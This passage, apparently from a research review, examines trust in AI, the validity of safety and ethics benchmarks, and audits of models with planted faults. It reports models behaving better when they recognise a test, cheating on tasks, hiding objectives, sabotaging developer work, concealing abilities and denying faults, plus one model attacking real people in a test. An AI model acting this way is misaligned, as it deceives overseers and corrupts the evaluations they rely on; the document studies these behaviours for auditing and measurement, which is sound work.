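In principle, researchers can test whether trust meets this definition by changing how trustworthy the system is and seeing whether trust changes. The bank could give some officers the old model and others the repaired one, and show both groups the usual explanations and audit summaries. If officers rely on the two models equally for young applicants, the explanations and summaries have failed to align trust with trustworthiness, even if the officers like them. Researchers can also keep the system as it is and add irrelevant detail to its explanations, which should leave trust unchanged.

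Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when a user can follow how the system reaches its decisions and finds that they match her idea of good reasoning. It is extrinsic when it rests on evidence about the system's behaviour, such as test results or an expert's assessment. Explanations mostly support intrinsic trust, and audits and benchmarks support extrinsic trust.

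Trust is particularly hard to justify with a certificate. Suppose a certificate requires a model to pass 1,000 tests without a failure. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses would earn it about 99 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 uses about 90 per cent of the time. The second model fails ten times as often, but the certificate would hardly distinguish the two. It would therefore justify trusting a model to avoid common failures, but mostly not rare ones.

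The definition requires only that trust respond, not that it respond by the right amount. An officer who became slightly more confident after a very large improvement would satisfy it. But avoiding overreliance depends as much on how much trust changes as on whether it changes.

### Trust and reliance

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting machines. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, separates trust from mere reliance by what happens when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours relied on his daily walk to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never taken on a duty to keep time for them. A person who trusts counts on another's goodwill, or on the other's accepting an obligation, and can feel betrayed.

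*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this to AI and to the European Union's guidelines on "trustworthy AI". Ryan argues that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill and cannot answer for what it does. He also warns that if the public learns to place its trust in the system, the company that built it and the organisation that uses it may escape responsibility.

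One answer is that "trust" has more than one use. Nguyen (2022), in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that to trust something is to stop checking it, so a climber can trust a rope and even feel betrayed when it snaps. This describes overreliance fairly well, since the officer who no longer questions the score has stopped checking it. Jacovi and colleagues' contract also requires no goodwill, only a shared understanding of what the system is supposed to do. Afroogh and colleagues define trust differently, as psychological confidence that comes from understanding or familiarity, and reliance as practical dependence on a system because it performs consistently.

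The loan example does not depend on which definition of "trust" is correct. If "trust" means a willingness to depend on something, the officer can trust the model, and the test of warranted trust applies to her. Ryan's point about responsibility still holds under that definition. A refused applicant never chose to depend on the model, but he has to depend on the bank, which can make and break promises. Evidence that the model is accurate does not show whether the bank will act on his complaint.

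## Whether ethics and safety benchmarks measure what they claim

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the concept it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers study traits that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion, using questionnaires that may measure something else. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why AI has the same problem. Users want to know whether a model can do mathematics well enough to file their taxes, and its score on a particular set of questions is only indirect evidence of that. Likewise, a bank that picks a chatbot for its good "bias" score wants to know how the chatbot will treat customers.

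*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and found that nearly all had weaknesses in how they defined the concept being measured, turned it into a test or supported their claims. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites the review's finding that only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

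### Convergence and discrimination

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two tests of construct validity that researchers now apply to AI. Scores for the same concept should agree across benchmarks (convergence), and scores for different concepts should agree less (discrimination). If two honesty benchmarks rank models in unrelated orders, either one of them measures something else or they use different definitions of honesty. If an honesty benchmark ranks models exactly as a mathematics benchmark does, it probably adds little information beyond the mathematics score.

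The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). For n models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four models differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

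Campbell and Fiske also warned that two measures can agree just because they use the same method. For example, people who tend to tick "agree" will get similar scores on two questionnaires about unrelated traits. For AI benchmarks, the method includes the question format and the scorer. Passing both tests doesn't prove that a benchmark is valid, since two benchmarks can agree because they share a mistake.

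### Agreement among safety benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, based mainly on how its makers described it. The capability labels were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The safety labels were refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias.

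The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored so close to the median model that the ranking meant little. On the other four, scores depended on whether a model gave its answer in the expected form. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, require a single-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 questions sampled have a two-step route, such as "west north", as the answer. Of the 53 models, 47 got all 52 of those questions wrong.

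Capability benchmarks with the same label usually ranked the models in similar orders. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The difference between safety and capability benchmarks was larger among models released since October 2024 (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so it does not come from including outdated models.

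Weak agreement between these tests doesn't prove that they are badly designed, because "bias" may cover several separate faults, and a model can have one without another. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not occur together. Even if the tests are well designed, a buyer who reads a single bias score as a measure of bias in general is mistaken.

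Capability benchmarks failed the test of whether they measure distinct capabilities. When summarisation was excluded, benchmarks with different capability labels agreed as closely as benchmarks with the same label, probably because strong models do well at most tasks. The analysis did not adjust for this general ability.

General ability also affects safety scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. A company could therefore train a more capable model and report progress on safety without doing any safety work. In the newer data, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour still correlated slightly more with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, by an average of 0.04.

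On benchmarks for privacy and unsafe behaviour, by contrast, more capable models score worse. One of these benchmarks, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and models with fewer correct answers count as safer. Desai and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. The score therefore cannot distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it but refuses to give it. The difference matters because attackers can sometimes get around a refusal, but cannot extract knowledge the model lacks.

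Over-refusal benchmarks did much better. Researchers created them because a model that refuses everything gets full marks on a refusal benchmark. Models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. OR-Bench, one of the over-refusal benchmarks, also correlated far more with the others than with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks. It seems easier to build a valid test for a narrow, well-defined fault than for a broad concept like bias.

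### What a bias score measures

Companies often report results on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In a typical item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it misreads the passage.

Desai and colleagues therefore suspected that BBQ's accuracy score measures reasoning. They found that its average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with the other bias benchmarks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that almost any test on which strong models do well would seem closer to reasoning. The items themselves are better evidence, because a developer could raise the score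 by improving the model's reading without changing its prejudices.

BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies more often report accuracy. BBQ was the only bias benchmark OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the only one Anthropic reported when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

The fairness test in another benchmark, DecodingTrust, has a different flaw. The model has to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, sex, race and education, and it scores better the more equal its predictions are across groups. Incomes differ between groups, so a model whose predictions reflect existing inequality more accurately may score worse. As in the COMPAS dispute, the result depends on which definition of fairness is used, and readers can't tell that from the benchmark's name.

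### How much depends on the scorer

A bias score can depend more on the choice of benchmark than on the kind of bias the benchmark is supposed to detect. Desai and colleagues found that gender and race bias scores from the same benchmark agreed far more than gender bias scores from different benchmarks, with average correlations differing by 0.72. Campbell and Fiske warned about this shared-method effect.

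The choice of scorer may have a similar effect. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those that used an AI scorer ranked models similarly, and sharing a label made no further difference. But nearly all of the refusal benchmarks used an AI scorer and none of the others did, so this comparison can hardly separate the effect of the scorer from the effect of what the benchmark tests.

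Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of a benchmark's prompts from the effect of its scorer. They used five benchmarks of harmful output, all with categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies. The scorer includes the AI model that reads the replies, its instructions, the scale and the cut-off for "unsafe". They ran each set of prompts on 13 open models and had all five scorers judge the same replies, which gave 25 combinations of prompts and scorer. Any difference between the scorers' results on the same prompts therefore comes from the scoring.

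For the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the share of replies rated unsafe ranged from almost all to about one in eight.

| Scorer taken from | What counts as unsafe | Replies rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | The reply gives some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | The reply doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | The reply raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
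| HEx-PHI | The reply complies with a request that breaks policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | The reply contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

A company could report any of these figures truthfully. The 97 per cent comes from a scorer so strict that it rates nearly every model unsafe on any set of prompts, which makes it useless for comparing models. An auditor who sees only the percentage cannot know this, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell want safety scores published with the scoring model, its instructions and the cut-off.

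Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive, and the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models. The size of both effects matters more than which is larger, because a safety score that typically moves by 10 to 15 percentage points with choices most readers never see cannot support fine comparisons between models.

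Large safety differences between models remained consistent. Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest models under every combination that could distinguish between models. Two models altered to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. Rankings in the middle varied much more, and one model adapted for finance ranged over nine places. The three models whose rankings varied most were all adapted for finance or medicine. Organisations often deploy adapted models like these, so the scores are least dependable for models that buyers may most need to assess.

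Agreement also depended on the type of harm. For each of ten harm categories, Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how well different benchmarks agreed on that category and how well it agreed with other categories in the same benchmark. A category passed if the first figure was higher.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
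| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the fraud, physical harm, adult content and economic harm categories passed. The scorers disagreed most about borderline replies. For example, if someone asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others object only to usable instructions. Some flag a reply that refuses but then discusses the subject. These are partly disagreements about what a model should do, so a technical improvement to the scorer would not settle them.

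### Comparisons based on few models

Results like these can change when researchers add models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. Another, AgentHarm, tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks.

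Seven models seemed to show a trade-off, in which those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

This affects how to read Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results by category, which came from only 13 models. The four categories that passed did so by 0.003 to 0.029, and a different set of models could easily have reversed those results. Hate, political campaigning and privacy fell short by 0.33 to 0.40, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

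The same study found two ways in which a bad system can get a good score. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is

2 × 0.527 × 1/(0.527 + 1) = 0.690

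Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If accuracy were calculated separately for safe and unsafe records and then averaged, always giving the same answer would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

AgentHarm's score, as used here, is based on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, whether or not it refuses. A weak model can therefore look safe because it fails at the task. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best AgentHarm score, was one of the least knowledgeable models in the comparison, and on R-Judge it labelled 96 per cent of harmless records unsafe. It may be cautious, but these scores cannot rule out that it was simply unable to complete the harmful tasks.

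There was also some evidence that tests of similar behaviour agree. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with the models' safety on a separate set of harmful requests disguised to get past their safeguards. The two tests have different formats but measure nearly the same thing, compliance with harmful requests. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on 19 models, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

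### Tests of moral judgment

Most tests of moral judgment are open to LaCroix and Luccioni's objection that ethics has no agreed answers to score against. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 of them compared the models' answers with a reference answer. All but one asked for a verdict on a case, and fewer than half asked for reasons. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging.

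Snoswell and colleagues are most concerned about what they call moral packaging. Almost every test describes a situation in a few sentences and includes the facts that matter morally, so the model only has to weigh them. A model had to pick out the moral issue from a stream of ordinary information in only one of the 69 papers.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, compared language models with members of the public on five skills, including identifying the morally important features of a case, weighing them and noticing what information was missing. On published test cases, the models generally did better than the people, and GPT-4o was significantly better on four of the five skills. When the researchers wrote new cases that hid the important features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language, several models did significantly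 worse than the people.

*Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by MINT Lab, which also ran the experiment, concludes that standard benchmarks may leave the model little of the moral reasoning to do. That is a fair reading, but the new cases differed from the old ones in more than one way, and a model might have seen the published cases in training. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may handle hidden details better, but the older tests would still have the same flaw.

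*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) draws a related distinction between moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A medical chatbot that advises a patient to tell her family about a diagnosis may have weighed her circumstances, or may give everybody the same advice. Testers cannot tell which from one version of the case. The advice should change if a relevant fact changes, for example if her husband is violent, but not if an irrelevant one does. Haas and colleagues propose combining tests designed to disprove a model's apparent competence with tests designed to confirm it. They also treat moral pluralism as a problem for systems used worldwide, since people in different places may reasonably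 expect different answers.

Scoring a model's reasoning avoids the need to choose a correct verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 scoring criteria, at least 20 per dilemma, written by people trained in moral philosophy. A criterion might require the model to mention a particular person's interests, or penalise it for recommending something illegal. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and an AI scorer checks which ones the reasoning meets.

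The researchers tested whether the criteria favour one side by having experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. This supports the claim that the test can score reasoning without requiring a particular answer, although 30 cases are too few to reveal a small bias.

The 14 models tested on *MoReBench* satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48 per cent of those on weighing considerations logically. A benchmark that tested only for harmful advice would have missed this weakness. *MoReBench* scores also had little or no correlation with results in mathematics, coding and general reasoning (between −0.25 and 0.22), so the benchmark seems to pass the discrimination test, which many safety benchmarks fail.

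Another possible explanation for that result is that the score partly measures how much a model writes. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company, apparently because they wrote out longer reasoning and so met more criteria. After a correction for length, the largest model came top in four of the five families compared. The score also applies mainly to the reasoning a model produces before its answer, which was only loosely related to the quality of the answer. Evidence that *MoReBench* scores agree with those from other tests of moral reasoning would help to settle what the benchmark measures.

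### Stated values and concrete choices

Many ethics tests consist of questions about a model's values. The answers predict behaviour only if the values a model states are related to its decisions. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes et al., 2024) tested this link using two questionnaires that psychologists designed for people, one about general values such as care and loyalty and the other about how wrong specific acts are.

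GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered each questionnaire about as consistently as people do. But according to MINT Lab, their stated values explained only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in their judgments of specific acts, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people. A high score on the general questionnaire was therefore almost useless for predicting how these models would judge a specific case. Both models are now several generations old, and the link between stated values and specific judgments is modest even for people.

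Wording can also give away the expected answer. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter discusses a benchmark question from a tourist choosing between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary in Thailand. The question deliberately omits animal welfare so that it resembles a real one. However, people who compare treks with sanctuaries online are almost always arguing that sanctuaries are kinder, so a model can give the approved answer by completing a familiar pattern. It might still book the trek if a user asked it to plan a whole holiday and the elephants were one item among thirty. Testing that would mean having the model plan the holiday, which costs more and is harder to score.

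### Evaluation awareness

Some models respond more cautiously when they recognise a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it affects some scores more than others. Physics scores are fairly safe from it, because knowing that a question comes from a test doesn't help a model answer it, although a model could deliberately do badly. Scores for honesty or restraint are far more vulnerable, because a model that recognises the test can behave well until it is over.

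Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it classifies as real and 1 per cent of those it identifies as tests. If it detects 80 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent. A later version that detects 95 per cent of tests would score 1.45 per cent. Its developer would report that misbehaviour had fallen by almost half, but users would still encounter it in 10 per cent of cases.

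Models now commonly recognise that they are being tested. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model. In 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test in a way that affected a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test scores for evaluation awareness.

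A small experiment suggests how large this effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one task, chosen because it had looked revealing in earlier tests, and the models were told about the benchmark, which may not affect them in the same way as guessing that they are being tested. Even so, a drop from 34 to 7 per cent is large enough to turn a bad benchmark score into a good one.

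The opposite error is to excuse bad behaviour because the model believed nothing was at stake. Researchers investigated an incident in which a model attacked real people during a test, and found that it often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. A model's awareness that it is being evaluated therefore weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones.

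### What benchmarks are still good for

Despite these faults, benchmarks have practical advantages over the other three practices. They need little computing time. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on a high-end AI chip for their whole study, or roughly half an hour for each open model on each benchmark. Most benchmarks are also public, so, as Kearns points out, other people can reproduce and check a result. Every validity study described here depended on this access; rescoring the same replies five ways, for example, required the prompts and scorers.

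Repeating a fixed test is particularly useful for catching regressions, where a new version of a system does worse than the old one. The bank in the loan example could measure its repair because it tested both versions of the model on the same borrowers, and it could have seen a new fault just as easily. Construct validity matters less for this purpose. Even if BBQ's accuracy score mostly measures careful reading, a developer who saw it fall suddenly would know that an update had broken something.

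Benchmarks that have become too easy to rank the best models can still be used to detect when a new version performs worse. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores are bunched together, in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. If every recent model scores about 98 per cent, the benchmark is no use for ranking them, but a new version that scores 90 per cent still needs attention.

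The developer has to keep the prompts and the scorer fixed and test enough cases. If harmful replies rise from 20 to 35 in 1,000 prompts, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4 per cent of the time. With 200 prompts, the same rates would give 4 and 7 harmful replies, a difference too small to indicate a change. Running a refusal benchmark together with an over-refusal benchmark also reveals when a model has merely begun to refuse more requests of every kind, because it will improve on the first and get worse on the second.

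## Tests of audits and explanations on models with known faults

When an audit of a real system finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the system is sound or the auditor missed a fault. Researchers get around this by deliberately giving a model a fault, so that they know the right answer in advance, and then testing whether an auditor or explanation tool finds it. The bank in the loan example could train a copy of its model on records altered to make everyone from one postcode look like a defaulter, and count how many auditors worked out what was wrong. If it also gave them a copy trained on the original records, it could count false alarms.

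### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. AI companies often train a language model using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers. Anthropic's model had learned to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

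Four teams are too few to compare auditing methods, and a team that knows the answer can't play again. For *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the same game many times. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to stick to its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

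Winning depended on the interpretability tools and the search of the training data. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs, at least for faults that the model was trained to conceal. But Anthropic had developed its agents on this game, so the success rates may overstate the agents' ability.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, released in February 2026, contains 56 models and so gives a broader basis for conclusions about auditing than a single model does. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and planted each one in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The four copies combine two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as subtly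 favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing the results that the tests expect into the code when a programming problem is impossible.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another AI model judged at least one of them correct. The auditor ran 16 times on each model in each configuration, so every success rate below is based on 896 runs.

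| What the agent had | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in which the model continues plain text outside the chat format, with a helper model writing the openings | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in which the model continues a reply that somebody else has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
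| Transcripts and summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, though ordinary chat products don't usually offer them. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat (34.5 to 35.0 per cent). No configuration gave the agent a helper for ordinary chat, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the unusual techniques and how much from trying more prompts.

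Five of the tools read or changed the model's internal activity. One was a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into many separate features, ideally each matching a concept that a person can name. Two were forms of steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activity while the model runs, for example to push its answers towards honesty.

These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the group of models that was easiest to audit. They made almost no difference on models that had the same training against admitting their behaviour but had learned it in the other way. On models with the stronger training against admitting, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than without them. No tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest quarter of the models. An auditor of a commercial model would not know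 which of these groups the model resembled.

Some tools had large effects on individual models that don't show in the averages. One model is sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. In its easiest version, chat alone exposed this in 1 run of 16. The sparse autoencoder exposed it in 8, because it showed the agent features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about those topics. Prefilling with a helper exposed it in 15. Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everybody else. None of the internal tools helped with this model. User sampling with a helper exposed one version of it in 15 runs of 16 and another in 14, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

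*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar pattern in models trained to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. Tools that read the models' internals helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but the best black-box techniques helped more.

A newer tool has since matched or beaten the AuditBench results. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used many models with known planted behaviours to train an add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviour when asked. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59 per cent of AuditBench runs. The paper gives 53 per cent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for theirs, so the lead may be only one percentage point. On a replica of the model from the 2025 game, the add-on elicited descriptions of 16 of 52 planted behaviours,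 compared with 2 without it, but never of the objective behind them, which an auditor would still have had to work out.

### Having evidence and using it

Some AuditBench tools produced good evidence that didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it.

Agents often ignored a useful tool. They never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Other tools distracted them. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up suspicions taken from the summaries. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued these false leads.

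Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from what they saw. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which is a strong clue. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and did not check whether the model's solutions were genuine.

A similar problem appeared when Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, they prepared three models that sabotaged Anthropic's own work and two harmless ones. An auditing agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models and wrote reports. On its own, the agent pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but it lost these when it averaged the scores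 and summarised thousands of transcripts. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

This is good evidence that the audit works in the basic case, where a model misbehaves openly. None of the saboteurs had been trained to conceal what they were doing, and the classifying was done by a single auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. The result also suggests that companies relying on automated audits could improve them cheaply by having somebody read the worst transcripts.

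### Misses and false alarms

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent knows this and isn't penalised if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. A real auditor who reported ten suspicions about every product, at least nine of them unfounded, would soon lose her clients.

It may also be unfair to count some of the misses against the auditor, because the model may have barely shown its fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, apparently from a smaller set that Sheshadri and colleagues released alongside the main 56. Under criteria set in advance, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all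 56 of the main models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, but a model can meet that standard and still show its behaviour only weakly.

Tests that include harmless models reveal more about false alarms, and their results vary widely. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor put the chance that each harmless model was a saboteur below 50 per cent, though he noted some red flags that a real audit would have to follow up. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that concealed their abilities. They classified one of five models correctly, then two of five with more powerful methods, even though retraining removed the fault from every model that had it.

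Shenoy and colleagues tried their add-on on the two faulty models from that game. About 33 per cent of the add-on's answers described some concealment of ability, but so did 15.8 per cent of its answers on models with other faults. If one model in twenty conceals its abilities, a single such answer would raise the probability that a given model does so from 5 per cent to only about 10 per cent. An auditor can ask many questions and compare the rates of such answers, but needs sound models for the comparison.

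### Planted cues and feature attributions

Researchers have tested explanation tools in the same way, often on image models, where a feature attribution is a heat map over the picture. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every child in a data set who had not reached puberty. A model trained on these images to judge bone age learned to rely on the tag.

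On X-rays with the tag, the heat maps for this model mostly highlighted the tag, but heat maps for a sound model that ignored the tag also highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the tag and unrelated images score close to 0, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the faulty model and between 0.46 and 0.61 for the sound one. When the planted cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, all four methods did poorly at revealing it.

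Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and warned some of them beforehand that it might rely on irrelevant cues. Among those who were not warned, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so the explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only one method led to a clear rejection, with a median of 2. That method tests whether a concept the user names, such as stripes, affects the output, so it works only for users who already suspect a particular cue. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, based on a different measure, that some explanation methods may be able to detect cues nobody suspected.

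A larger and more recent test used decisions much like the bank's. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no to cases described by ten fields, such as the price and colour of a car. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the fields. A third of the models were trained to explain their decisions truthfully, a third were trained to cite fields that played no part, and a third were not trained to give explanations. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with one extra source of information, and had to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. Guessing would be right about half the time.

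| Extra information | Model not trained to explain | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best feature attribution | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model to explain itself was the best method when its explanations were truthful, but it slightly worsened the agent's performance when they were false. Feature attribution improved predictions in all three groups, while the sparse autoencoder did not improve them in any. The attributions that worked were based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, not on Shapley values.

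They were better at showing which fields mattered than how the model used them. For models not trained to explain, the best attribution raised the agent's F1 score for naming the right fields from 62 to 78 per cent. But when the rule used four fields, accuracy rose only from 57 to 61 per cent, because the agent still couldn't work out the cut-off values. An auditor of the loan model might therefore learn that address history matters, but not how many months an applicant needs. Real models are larger and their rules messier, so the failure of the other tools in such a simple setting is probably more informative than the success of this one.

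### Whether written reasoning mentions the real cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may take this text as an explanation of the answer. To test whether the explanation is accurate, researchers change the question rather than the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint very probably changed the answer, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

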